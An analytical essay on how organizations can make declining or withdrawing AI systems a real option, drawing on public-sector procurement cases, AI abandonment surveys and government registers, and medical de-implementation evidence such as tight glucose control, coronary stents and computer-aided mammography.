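# Making non-deployment a real option in AI adoption decisions

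## What would make non-deployment a real option?

Organizations usually adopt artificial intelligence through a series of decisions. Someone proposes a system, a team pilots it, a manager approves the purchase, and the system goes into daily use. The organization can say no at any step by declining to buy or build the system, ending the pilot, or switching the system off years later. Few seem to have a working procedure for deciding not to use a system.

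Bristol City Council in England made an ordinary decision of this kind on 19 December 2025, when it approved an AI tool that transcribes and summarizes for its adult social care staff. *Magic Notes AI Transcription Tool* (2025), the published record of the decision, reports that in a successful pilot, which ended in August, staff had less paperwork, wrote more consistent assessments and spent more time with the people they served. Practitioners also tried two other AI tools. Under "alternative options considered", the record has one sentence on introducing no AI tool, under which practitioners would have continued to type up their notes by hand, which "was not ideal". It does not estimate what the typing costs or how accurate the typed notes are, and it does not mention ordinary dictation software or extra clerical help.

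The council may well have chosen correctly. The pilot went well, and the finance case, which the published record mentions but does not include, may contain a fuller comparison. But judging by that record, a director who had wanted to reject the tool in December would have had very little to propose instead.

### Non-deployment, withdrawal and abandonment

Non-deployment means not putting an AI system into use, either by declining to build or buy it or by ending a pilot. Withdrawal means ending the use of a system already in operation. Bristol would have chosen non-deployment if it had stopped after its pilot. Dropping the tool in 2028 would be withdrawal, and probably a harder decision, because staff will have arranged their work around it by then.

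Researchers have a wider word, abandonment, for stopping an AI system at any stage, but the two main studies of it define it differently. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) counts a decision as abandonment only when an organization stops designing, developing or using an algorithm because of its actual or potential harms. It contrasts abandonment with repair, which keeps the algorithm running and tries to fix it. One of its examples is an algorithm that cut home-care hours for disabled people in Arkansas, which the state dropped after a court invalidated it. *To Build or Not to Build* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) includes stopping for any reason and treats abandonment as neither good nor bad in itself. It uses a separate term, non-development, for deciding not to build a proposed system, which Johnson and colleagues count as abandonment if harm was the reason.

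*Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a government hospital in Southeast Asia that launched an information chatbot in December 2023 and discontinued it in February 2025. Few people used the chatbot, and it overlapped with other systems. The hospital's decision to stop didn't depend on anyone being harmed, so the case counts as abandonment under only one of the two definitions.

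| Decision | Kind | Chappidi and Singh | Johnson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A council declines to buy a tool because the gain is too small | Non-deployment | No term | No term |
| An agency drops a proposal to build a tool, fearing discrimination | Non-deployment | Non-development | Abandonment |
| A firm ends a pilot because staff ignore the tool | Non-deployment | Abandonment | No term |
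| The hospital switches off its little-used chatbot | Withdrawal | Abandonment | No term |
| Arkansas drops its home-care algorithm | Withdrawal | Abandonment | Abandonment |

The choice of definition affects what a study can find. Johnson and colleagues gathered campaigns against harmful algorithms, while Chappidi and Singh also surveyed practitioners and so found projects that ended because of money, data or changed priorities. The wider definition suits buyers better, because their reasons for stopping can be mundane. A buyer's plain refusal (the first row) fits neither definition comfortably, although it is probably the most common way for an organization to end up without a particular AI system.

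### The argument that not building can be right

Well before the current wave of AI, computing researchers were arguing that deciding not to build something can be a proper design outcome. Researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use computing systems, commonly draw design recommendations from their studies. *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (Baumer and Silberman, 2011) argued that the field should value "the implication not to design" just as much, and proposed three questions to help people recognize it.

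They ask whether an equally viable low-tech or no-tech approach exists. Their example is a proposal to map the warm and cool parts of a garden with temperature sensors to decide where to plant tomatoes. Gardeners have made that judgement for centuries, neighbours will share what they know, and the sensors need maintenance and eventually disposal. They also ask whether the technology might do more harm than the situation it addresses. Churchgoers in one study hesitated over a handheld device for taking notes during services because they thought it might disturb the stillness of worship. Finally, they ask whether the technology solves a version of the problem that a computer can handle instead of the problem people actually have. A carbon calculator can compare a hybrid car with a petrol car, but it does little to prompt the user to consider a bicycle.

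For Bristol, the question about low-tech alternatives can be answered from one sentence in the council's record. The question about substituted problems is harder. A transcription tool reduces typing, but it doesn't settle how much a social worker should have to write down in the first place.

Baumer and Silberman point out that they have built systems themselves, and one of their closing recommendations is headed "Don't Stop Building". They also wanted researchers to publish the designs they had dropped, with the reasons, and to study what happens when someone removes a technology from a setting, which they called "extravention". They treated refusal as a respectable conclusion but left each case to be decided on its facts.

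In a 2020 conference session on fairness and accountability in computing, *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, Barocas, Biega and colleagues took up the question of who decides whether a technology goes ahead. The session came at a time of moratoria on facial recognition and protests by technology workers. They noted that an engineer or student who flags a project as unacceptable typically gets no say, because someone higher up makes the decision. They asked what such a person could use to reach a judgement and defend it to superiors. They also asked what should follow a moratorium, since some people want to reject a technology for good and others want a pause until there are rules. Their one-page abstract does not answer these questions.

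Most of this argument is aimed at people who make technology, but most organizations that face a decision about AI are buying it. Leon, Eslami and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchasing in seven US cities. They write that most AI tools governments adopt come from outside vendors, and that purchasing practices shaped by decades-old laws and norms determine which tools a city buys and who holds power over them afterwards. The system already exists when a buyer considers it, so the buyer decides only whether to adopt it. Deciding well depends less on design principles than on how the organization has set up the choice.

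### Four conditions

For a buyer or user of AI, non-deployment is a real option when four conditions hold:

1. Someone has assessed the alternative to deploying.
2. Someone has the authority to choose that alternative.
3. Choosing it takes no more justification than choosing to deploy.
4. It stays practicable after launch.

This is a working definition, and an organization can meet some of the conditions while failing others.

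Assessing the alternative means giving it the same kind of scrutiny as the tool. Evaluators call the alternative the comparator, and it may be current practice or something simpler than AI. In Bristol the comparator was typing notes by hand, and a fair test would have measured the time and errors of both typed and generated notes. Sometimes a buyer cannot run a fair test because the supplier holds the information needed. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, interviewed 16 people in three US public agencies. One of them described a purchased tool that rated road conditions and steered investment towards some of the city's wealthiest neighbourhoods. When the city asked why, the vendor replied that the information was proprietary. Officials there doubted that tougher contracts would help much, since a vendor that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else.

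Some agencies do have the authority to say no, though it can rest with one person. Another interviewee managed a team that developed a risk score to help staff screen reports of child maltreatment. The agency never deployed it because a director objected. The director had once been a teenage parent from a minority group whose own family came to the attention of child services, and assumed that the algorithm would not have helped. The manager thought it would have rated the family as very low risk. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone settled the disagreement with evidence. A veto like this stops a system, but others cannot easily check it, and the agency may lose it when the director leaves.

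Frontline workers in the same study had much less influence. They typically came in at the pilot stage, and one reported that colleagues ran the tool only as a formality, without evaluating it. In some cases nobody makes a decision at all, because the organization does not know it has received an AI system. Officials in one city said that vendors often add AI features to software the city already uses, through routine updates, without telling anyone.

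The requirement of equal justification is that if a two-page case is enough for a yes, a two-page case should be enough for a no. The two answers need not be equally likely, and a tool with strong evidence behind it should usually be adopted. Some people would go further, with a precautionary rule that requires a stronger case for a yes because a new system brings new risks. Kawakami and colleagues, however, found that most of the decision-makers they met favoured more AI. These decision-makers tended to attribute frontline objections to misunderstanding and to see their own task as "convincing" the doubters. A research worker who kept asking whom the tools were meant to benefit said that people were tired of hearing it. Chappidi and Singh found a similar bias in the available guidance, where very few of the toolkits for responsible AI development present stopping as an acceptable decision.

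After launch, an organisation may have a contractual right to stop using a system but be unable to exercise it in practice. The National Health Service in England has a £330 million contract with the US company Palantir for a data platform, and the contract contained a break clause. *UK Government to Extend Palantir's NHS Contract by Two Years* (Novara Media, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that a review had found it too disruptive to remove Palantir and change providers within four months. Later that month a health minister told MPs that the contract would run until 2029 and that a new tender would begin in late 2027 (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). An AI system that staff rely on every day would raise the same difficulty.

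The Southeast Asian hospital found leaving easier, partly because it had other systems to fall back on. Its innovation team reviewed the chatbot's costs and benefits and recommended closing it, and management agreed. Wang and Wang conclude that a hospital should examine how reversible a system is before buying it, and that the contract and pilot plan should settle who exports the data, who shuts the system down, how work continues in the meantime and who pays for the transition. Their evidence is thin, because this chatbot was the only permanent exit they could document among the hospital administrative and documentation systems they reviewed, and the case includes no figure for what leaving cost.

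### What medicine adds

Hospitals had trouble stopping low-value care long before they had AI. Low-value care is medical care whose likely benefit does not justify its harm or cost for the patient. Hasson, Nilsen and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical and conceptual investigation of de-implementation of low-value care*, define it instead as practice that current best evidence does not support. They suspect that its most common form is an effective treatment given to patients for whom nobody has shown a benefit. The same could happen with AI when a tool that works in one department spreads to another where no one has tested it.

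De-implementation means reducing or ending a medical practice that is ineffective, harmful or not worth its cost. *43 Ways to Leave Your Technology*, from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a review that found 43 terms for this process in 109 articles, including "disinvestment" and "de-adoption". One group of researchers objected that "disinvestment" implies that the outcome is already decided. They preferred "reassessment", which can lead to more use, less use, no change or a full stop. *Re-conceptualizing implementation outcomes of health innovations as modes or attributes* (2025) separates two forms of de-implementation, rejecting a practice outright and replacing it with something that seems better. The NHS plan for a new tender is a form of replacement, while a hospital that goes back to typed notes would be rejecting the tool.

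Research on why medical practices persist offers three explanations that might carry over to AI.

The default effect is the tendency to stay with whatever happens when nobody makes an active choice. Hasson and colleagues point out that changing a habit takes more time, effort and motivation than keeping it, and that workplaces are full of cues for the old behaviour. Launching an AI system changes the default, because doing nothing then keeps the system running instead of keeping it out.

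A sunk cost is money, time or reputation that has been spent and cannot be recovered. Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested in it. In medicine the investment is often personal, since a clinician's status and identity can depend on a particular practice.

Accountability is asymmetric when people are blamed more for one kind of mistake, such as failing to act, than for its opposite. For example, doctors order tests they know are unnecessary because they fear a malpractice claim or a missed diagnosis. An official deciding whether to adopt AI could be pushed either way, by fear of blame for holding back while other organizations automate or by fear of blame if the system hurts someone.

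## How often do organizations decline or withdraw AI?

Two recent surveys suggest that organizations often abandon or withdraw AI, even though defaults, sunk costs and fear of blame might discourage them from doing so. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), from a financial data company, reports that 42% of companies abandon most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), from a company that sells messaging and voice services to businesses, reports that 74% of large firms with a live AI agent in customer communications have had to shut one down or roll it back.

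Those two figures count different events, and neither includes proposals that an organization turned down at the start. They therefore don't show that the main problem is organizations stopping AI projects too often, although they seem to.

### Trials that end before production

S&P Global surveyed 1,006 mid-level and senior staff in North America and Europe. Those whose organizations had AI in production or in a proof of concept (a small trial of whether an idea works) reported that their organizations dropped an average of 46% of proofs of concept before production. 42% of companies dropped most of theirs.

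These numbers are older than press reports suggested. In June 2025, the *Fortune* article *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail* (Lazzaro, 2025) dated the 42% to "so far this year". But S&P Global closed that survey in November 2024 and ran the previous one in late 2023, so the rate jumped during 2024, several generations of models ago. A shorter summary by S&P Global (2025) adds that the rate had been falling before 2024.

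S&P Global has since run a 2026 edition, but only subscribers can see the data, and the public summary gives no new abandonment rate. The summary, *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026), describes a clogged pipeline in which many projects stay in limited deployment, although companies see most projects as delivering value. These stalled projects count as neither dropped nor adopted, and some companies may leave them in that state to avoid deciding.

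S&P Global calls a scrapped proof of concept a failure and attributes the rise to haste, with some evidence. Companies with above-average failure rates weigh fewer factors when they choose projects (4.2 on average, against 4.9 for the others), and fewer of them check whether they have the data they need. But a proof of concept is meant to show cheaply whether something works, and a company that never dropped one would either be unusually good at predicting what works or not be testing rigorously. The 46% figure counts sensible stops together with wasted effort.

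In a survey of 1,303 respondents by the research firm Gartner (2026), stopping weak AI projects was associated with success. The "high performers", which track returns closely and regularly reallocate or discontinue weak projects, reported positive returns on 81% of their AI initiatives. This is partly arithmetic, since dropping losing projects raises the share of winners among those that remain.

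The S&P Global question also misses AI projects that were refused before a trial. An IT manager at a manufacturer, interviewed by S&P Global, described "constantly pushing the brakes" on AI goals from senior executives because the benefits did not seem to outweigh the cost of integration. If those goals never led to a trial, they do not count towards the 46%, and the manufacturer could appear to turn down AI rarely.

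### Systems already in use

Sinch's survey is more relevant to withdrawal because it asked about live systems. In January 2026, Sinch surveyed 2,527 managers and executives responsible for AI in customer communications at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Sinch paid for the survey, and an independent panel recruited the respondents. According to Sinch's methodology note, *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), the survey screened out organizations that were neither deploying AI in customer communications nor planning to, so it excludes every company that had decided against the technology.

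Sinch's *Pilot purgatory is over* (2026) reports that 74% of companies with AI agents already running had at some point rolled back or shut one down because of a governance failure. These companies made up 62% of the sample, so the rollbacks affected a little under half of all companies surveyed. Of the companies with agents running, about 31% cited a leak of personal or other data, 21% hallucination or risk to the brand, 17% an inability to audit what the agent had done, and 6% other governance reasons.

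The survey counts a company that took one of its fifty agents offline for an afternoon the same way as a company that closed its whole programme. Sinch says that 74% of organizations have had to shut down a live agent, but some of them may only have returned to an earlier version. The survey also misses some withdrawals, since its question leaves out agents that companies retired because they cost too much or because customers ignored them.

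The rate was higher, at 81%, among companies that described their guardrails as fully mature. Sinch suggests that these companies have better monitoring and see failures that others miss. They may also run more agents, since Sinch found that companies with more mature guardrails were further along in deployment, at least in financial services. Sinch also concludes that a company's communications infrastructure should supply many of the safety systems that engineers now build themselves. Sinch sells communications infrastructure, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

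The accounting and consulting firm KPMG asked about cost instead of failure. According to the trade site PPC Land's *KPMG finds 49% cut AI agent rollouts when costs outran value* (2026), KPMG asked 2,145 senior leaders whether they had questioned, delayed or scaled back AI agents because expected costs had begun to outweigh the value. Of these leaders, 24% had scaled back or narrowed a deployment, 25% had delayed or paused further rollout, and 22% had questioned the deployment without changing course. Another 24% thought costs and value were still in line, and 5% had not deployed agents. KPMG presented the results as good news in *Growing adoption signals progress as cost visibility and accountability drive AI value* (2026).

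Those answers add up to 100%, so the published results have no category for companies that stopped using agents altogether. Companies that narrowed a deployment or paused a rollout were still using agents. The 22% that doubted whether the system was worth its cost but carried on as before fit the premise best.

Government registers come closer to showing the true rate of withdrawal, because they list systems that continue as well as those that end. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies, except the Department of Defense and the intelligence community, to report their AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use as retired if the agency listed it the previous year and has since stopped developing or using it.

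*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register based on OMB's file, lists 3,611 uses for 2025, 314 of them retired. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives the retired share as roughly 9%. But the rate should be calculated from the 2024 list, because only uses on that list can retire in 2025. That list had 2,133 entries by FedScoop's count, which makes the rate about 15%. The 2025 total also grew for reasons unrelated to adoption. NASA, for example, went from 18 uses to 425 and attributed the increase to changes in reporting.

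Even the 15% figure is rough. Agencies report a tool as retired whether they gave up on it half-built or switched it off after daily use, and the form has no field for the reason or the end date. No status covers a pilot that begins and ends between two annual lists. Agencies also don't individually list twenty common uses, such as transcribing meetings and drafting documents, unless the use is high-impact, so they can drop an ordinary transcription tool without recording a retirement.

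Tracking a single system from year to year is also difficult because some agencies leave out identifiers. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) used agency and name to match just over 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists, about half of the 2024 entries. The rest may have changed names, fallen outside the reporting rules or ended without anyone reporting it.

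### Why projects end, and who decides

Chappidi and Singh reviewed about 160 academic and other sources and sorted the reasons for abandoning AI into six categories. They then applied the categories to two sets of cases, one from a public database of AI incidents and one from their own survey of practitioners. A single case can fall into several categories.

| Category | Examples | Incident cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
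|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, privacy, overreliance | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | Objections from staff, users or campaigners | 45 | 8 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | Data protection law, liability | 37 | 1 |
| Development lifecycle challenges | Poor data, weak performance, low use in a pilot | 23 | 14 |
| Organizational dynamics | Changed priorities, no sponsor among the leadership | 10 | 9 |
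| Resource constraints | Cost, lack of expertise, cheaper to buy | 4 | 9 |

These counts come from the paper's summary table. Its text gives different numbers for four categories of incident: 48 for stakeholder feedback, 38 for legal concerns, 26 for development challenges and 3 for organizational dynamics. The order of the four most common reasons is the same in both.

The incident cases come from the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced record of AI incidents and controversies that had 2,109 entries in October 2025. Chappidi and Singh searched its column on organizations' responses for words such as "termination" and "withdrawal" and found 143 entries. They removed 52 entries that did not involve AI, or in which the organization had only changed the system or had later brought it back. In 77 of the remaining 91 cases, the system was already deployed.

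The repository's figure of 91 out of 2,109, about 4%, does not reliably show how often organizations abandon troubled systems, because the repository depends on publicity. If an owner quietly switched a system off a year after the bad press, the entry might never show it. The count also depends on when it was made, because some suspensions are temporary. Others apply in only one place. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh.

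Chappidi and Singh recruited survey respondents through professional networks and mailing lists and kept 28 who worked on AI systems. The respondents reported 12 systems that were abandoned, 5 that went ahead although the respondent thought they should have stopped, and 23 that the respondent considered suitable. The 17 survey cases in the table combine the first two groups. Only one of the 12 abandoned systems, a chatbot for public assistance applications, had reached deployment.

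The 12 abandoned systems were dropped mostly for ordinary reasons. The paper's appendix lists at least one development problem for each, such as too little data or no agreed measure of success. Five lacked leadership support, and three raised ethical concerns. One of the five projects that continued was a tool to extract details from leases. The respondent had warned about hallucinations, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

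The sample is too small to treat 12 out of 17 as a success rate for stopping doubtful projects, and participants chose both to take part and which projects to describe. Chappidi and Singh note that practitioners were more inclined to report projects that continued than ones that ended.

Most respondents reported no specific process, individual or organizational, for deciding whether to go ahead with a system, which bears more directly on whether saying no is a real option. One asked for "a centralized AI strategy for the organization". Without a set process, these projects often ended because a sponsor lost interest, priorities moved or the data never arrived. Four teams lacked ground truth, the verified answers used to test a model, and two of them stopped only after they had reached the modelling stage. A rule requiring a check for ground truth before any modelling might have saved those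 two teams the work.

### The missing denominator

Refusals leave the fewest records. A manager may reject an AI tool suggested in a meeting without anyone writing it down. S&P Global starts counting at the proof of concept, OMB starts when an agency begins to develop or acquire a system, and Sinch excluded organizations that had no plans to deploy. OMB requires agencies that use no AI to post a public notice, which is the closest thing to an official record of refusal, but they need not give a reason or say whether they considered any tools. Collections of cases, such as hospitals' accounts of tools they retired or a list of 61 cancelled government systems, include systems that ended but leave out those that continued.

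Suppose a company considers 100 AI proposals in a year. It rejects 50 and tries out the other 50, then drops 23 of those trials and puts 27 tools into use, three of which it withdraws before the year ends. The company would answer S&P Global's question with 46%, the share of trials it dropped. However, 73% of the proposals never came into use, and the company withdrew 11% of the tools that did. Another company might try out every proposal and drop 46 trials out of 100. It would also answer 46%, although it rejected no proposals before trying them.

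Organizations often drop AI trials, so the claim that they seldom say no is wrong about trials. The 15% figure from US agencies could overstate how often agencies withdraw working systems, because it includes unfinished projects, or understate it, because it misses unreported withdrawals. There is no figure for refusals. The claim that few organizations have a procedure for saying no is better supported, though the evidence here comes from 28 people.

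A true rate would need a separate base for each kind of decision:

- For refusals, the number of proposals declined, divided by all proposals that reached a decision in the same period.
- For pilots, the number that ended without deployment, divided by all pilots that started in the same period. Someone would have to follow each one to its outcome, or the pilots that linger for years would distort the rate.
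- For withdrawals, the number of systems taken out of use during a year, divided by the number in use when the year began.

An organization could collect most of this in one log if it entered each proposal before anyone knew the outcome and gave it a permanent identifier. If a proposal or system ended, the entry would also need the date, the reason, who made the decision and any replacement. A check a year later would show whether the system had come back. OMB already collects start dates and the stage of each use, so it would mainly have to add end dates, reasons and entries for rejected proposals, and enforce the identifiers it already requires.

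Survey companies could improve their estimates of withdrawal by asking how many AI systems an organization had in use on 1 January and how many of those it has since stopped using, rather than whether it has ever stopped using one.

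## Does evidence of no benefit make organizations stop?

Medicine offers a better test than counts of abandoned AI systems, which do not show whether organizations abandon the right ones. Researchers sometimes run a large trial of a treatment that hospitals already use, publish a clearly negative result, and then check patient records to see who stopped using it. In the best-studied cases, some doctors responded to the negative result, though often less fully than they had responded to the favorable evidence that made the treatment popular.

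### How often accepted practices fail a test

A medical reversal occurs when a study finds that an established practice is no better than an older or lesser one. In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading medical journal and found 363 that tested a practice already in use. The practice was no better than a lesser alternative in 146 of them (40%) and held up in 138 (38%), and the rest were inconclusive.

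Some of the same researchers later reviewed 3,017 randomized trials from three journals and found 396 reversals (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*). In one of these reversals, adults in a weight-loss programme who wore an activity tracker lost 3.5 kg over two years, while those who kept their own records on a website lost 5.9 kg.

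The 396 reversals are 24% of the 1,644 trials of established practices. They are 13% of all the trials, but the other 1,373 trials tested new practices, which had no established use to overturn. The share is lower in cancer medicine, where *The frequency of medical reversals* lists 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

The rates differ partly because the reviewers used different rules. Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked each candidate reversal against systematic reviews, which pool the research on a question, and excluded 19 that the reviews contradicted. Systematic reviews confirmed about half of the final 396 reversals, and for the rest they were inconclusive or did not exist.

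These figures suggest that years of routine use are weak evidence of benefit. A firm that justifies an AI tool by pointing to how many others have bought it is relying on the same kind of evidence. The figures don't measure the share of all medical practices that are ineffective, because researchers tend to test practices that somebody already doubts, and journals may favour surprising results.

Prasad and his colleagues classified published results but did not check whether doctors changed what they did afterwards. Finding that out means following one practice through patient records, and blood-sugar control in intensive care is a particularly well-documented case.

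### Tight blood-sugar control

Critically ill patients often develop high blood sugar, and those who do are more likely to die. In 2001 a team in Leuven, Belgium, published a trial of 1,548 patients in a single surgical intensive care unit. The team gave one group enough insulin to hold blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre, known as tight control. The other group's target range started at about 180. According to *International recommendations for glucose control in adult non diabetic critically ill patients*, 4.6% of the patients under tight control died in the unit, compared with 8.0% of the others.

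Adigbli, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*, recount that many professional organizations recommended tight blood sugar control and that hospitals adopted it fairly quickly. The recommendations rested mainly on the Leuven trial and a second trial by the same team, which found fewer complications among medical patients but no fewer deaths. Treggiari, Karir and colleagues (2008), in *Intensive insulin therapy and mortality in critically ill patients*, pointed out that only one randomized trial had shown an unequivocal benefit, and that most of its patients were recovering from heart surgery. By then, investigators elsewhere had stopped two trials early in which tight control caused more cases of dangerously low blood sugar without saving lives.

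The NICE-SUGAR trial, which covered 6,104 patients in 42 hospitals, most of them in Australia and New Zealand, should have settled the matter. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) compared a blood sugar target of 81 to 108 mg/dL with a target of 180 or less. After 90 days, 27.5% of the patients under tight control had died, against 24.9% of the others, or about one additional death for every 38 patients treated. Severe low blood sugar affected 6.8% of patients under tight control and 0.5% of the rest.

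Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care*, examined the records of 353,464 patients in 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. (Bejaimal and Jiang (2015), in *Tight glycemic control common in ICUs despite evidence-based literature*, give a total of 377,861 for the same study.) Before the Leuven trial, 17.2% of patients had blood sugar in the tight range on their first day. After the trial, that share grew by 1.7% of its own value each quarter. It did not change after NICE-SUGAR, and was 27.5% at the end of 2012.

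Niven and colleagues had blood-sugar readings but no records of insulin treatment, so their measure is imperfect. Some patients have normal blood sugar without treatment, which is presumably why 17% were in the tight range before the Leuven results came out. The new practice therefore probably accounts for only about 10 patients in every 100, and those are the ones for whom doctors could have stopped it. The one quick response to NICE-SUGAR was that the share of patients with low blood sugar fell by about a fifth, then levelled off. Units may have become more careful about giving too much insulin while keeping the same target.

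Their caution about the target had some justification, since the harm in NICE-SUGAR has not proved general. *A patient-level meta-analysis of intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* (Adigbli, Li and colleagues, 2024) pooled individual records from the randomized trials and found that tight control neither reduced the risk of death nor helped any subgroup examined. It did increase severe low blood sugar, and that risk, with no benefit to offset it, is still reason to stop the treatment.

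Profit probably doesn't explain why tight control survived, because it was expensive to provide. A blog post from the Society of Hospital Medicine, *ICU Glycemic Control*, estimated that it took about one full-time nurse's work around the clock in a 16-bed unit where nearly half the patients were eligible. The post also criticized the use of tight control as an official measure of hospital quality. A unit that relaxed its target might therefore have scored worse on quality even if it saved money.

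### Why Australia and New Zealand had nothing to stop

*Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* (Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues, 2013) examined 176,505 patients in 49 units during the two years before NICE-SUGAR and the two years after it. It counted a unit as practising tight control if its typical patient's blood sugar averaged below about 116 on the first day. No unit met that standard in either period, and average blood sugar rose only from about 143 to 145, so the absence of tight control after the trial doesn't show that units abandoned it in response.

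Either doctors there had not followed the recommendations of the time, or they had tried to and missed the target. Kaukonen and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 41% of units said they used tight control for at least some patients, but the measured first-day average was about 157. In Germany, 65% of units believed they used it for patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), but only 6% of those patients were in the range. The AI surveys in the previous section have the same weakness, since they rely on managers' reports of what their organizations do.

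The NICE-SUGAR researchers list several general reasons for doctors' reluctance: the danger of low blood sugar, doubts that the Leuven result would apply to other hospitals, the difficulty of hitting the target and the staff it would need. They also based their looser target on surveys of existing practice in units in Australia, New Zealand and Canada. It seems likely that doctors in these two countries were both slower to adopt the practice and more willing to randomize patients because they considered the question unsettled, though Kaukonen and colleagues did not test that.

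The comparison with the United States isn't like for like, because Niven and colleagues counted patients and used each patient's most extreme reading, while Kaukonen and colleagues classified whole units by an average. Many American units might also have failed the Australian test for tight control. The two studies do support the limited conclusion that hospitals which wait for a second large trial may have much less to undo. ACP's *ICUs were faster to adopt tight glycemic control than to deadopt it* (2015) reports that a commentary published with the American study drew the same lesson, advising that new practices be phased in gradually until real-world studies and reviews of several trials are available.

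Some intensive care units did loosen their control of blood sugar. In seven Dutch units, according to *Trends in practice of blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (2015), average blood sugar rose between 2008 and 2014 and fewer readings fell in the normal range. The changes came more often after a unit rewrote its own guidelines than after the publication of NICE-SUGAR or of new international guidance. The trial seems to have affected these units most once their own guidelines reflected it.

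### Stents and the difference a replacement makes

Doctors might give up a technology because something better arrives or because they learn that it doesn't work as well as they thought. In *The When and Why of Abandonment*, Greenwood, Agarwal and colleagues separated these two reasons using data on coronary stents, the mesh tubes that hold a narrowed heart artery open. They used records of about two million patients admitted to Florida hospitals from 1995 to 2007, a period with three changes in stent technology.

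For-profit hospitals dropped an older generation of stent faster than not-for-profit hospitals when a superior one appeared, but they were no faster when new information cast doubt on a stent's efficacy. Smith Brain Trust's *Know When to Update Your Technology* (2018), published by the university where most of the study's researchers worked, notes that the newer stents also cost more. Academic medical centres had the highest rates of abandonment in both situations. Greenwood and colleagues suggest that scientific norms weigh more heavily there against the economic gains from continuing to use a stent.

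They also found that differences between hospitals explained more of the variation than differences between individual doctors. For AI buyers, this suggests that the decision to stop depends mainly on the organization's incentives and rules, which a manager can influence. Well-informed staff may therefore not be enough.

Doctors sometimes change course very quickly. Stents that release a drug to keep the artery open were widely used by 2006, when a cardiology congress heard evidence that they could cause blood clots long after the operation. *Evolution of Coronary Stents* dates a decline in their use from 2006 to 2008. MedPage Today's *Drug-Eluting Stent Use Plunged with Evolving Evidence, Duke University Medical Center Study* reports that they lost 30% of market share, which the researchers called the most rapid change ever seen in cardiology practice.

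A cardiologist who distrusted drug-coated stents could use a plain metal one, so the patient still received a procedure and the hospital still billed for it. The COURAGE trial was harder to act on because it found that drugs alone worked as well as opening the artery for patients with stable angina, which is chest pain that comes on predictably with effort. *Comparative Effectiveness Research, COURAGE, and Technological Abandonment* examined discharge records from ordinary US hospitals, US veterans' hospitals and English hospitals, and found only a moderate decline in the procedure after the trial.

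Many hospitals still put in stents that these patients do not need. The Lown Institute applied its own criteria for overuse in *Unnecessary coronary stents cost Medicare as much as $800 million per year*. In South Carolina, 42% of stent procedures at one hospital met the criteria, compared with 6% at another. Doctors at both hospitals could read the same trials, so the gap fits the Florida finding that the hospital matters.

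### Computer-aided detection in mammography

The closest precedent for today's AI is computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks possible signs of breast cancer in mammograms. Radiologists read the images first, then displayed the software's marks and rechecked the marked areas. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such system in 1998.

In an early experiment reported in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer was diagnosed after a screening that found nothing. The radiologists caught the cancer in 42% of readings with CAD and 32% without it, but with CAD they also recalled more healthy women for further tests, 24% compared with 17%. The software had put at least one mark on 82% of the cancer-free cases.

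In real screening, only about five women in a thousand have cancer. If the rates in that experiment held, CAD would find one additional cancer among 2,000 women and cause about 140 unnecessary recalls. The rates probably wouldn't hold exactly, since the test used cancers that an earlier reading had missed, and radiologists in a test know that cancers are common. But the arithmetic shows why a tool that finds more cancers in a laboratory still needs a trial in ordinary clinics.

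Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, increased its payment for mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD) in 2002, and the technology spread rapidly. By 2008 radiologists used CAD on 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms.

Contrary evidence had appeared by then. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton and colleagues, 2007) compared clinics before and after they introduced CAD. The share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, biopsies rose by about a fifth, and the number of cancers found did not clearly increase.

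*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015), the fullest study, analysed more than 600,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per thousand mammograms both with and without CAD. With CAD, they caught 85.3% of the cancers present, compared with 87.3% without it.

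Clinics had chosen whether to use CAD, so the ones that did may have differed in other ways. Lehman and colleagues therefore also looked at 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software. Those radiologists missed more cancers when they used it, possibly because some of them trusted unmarked images too much, though the data could not show that directly.

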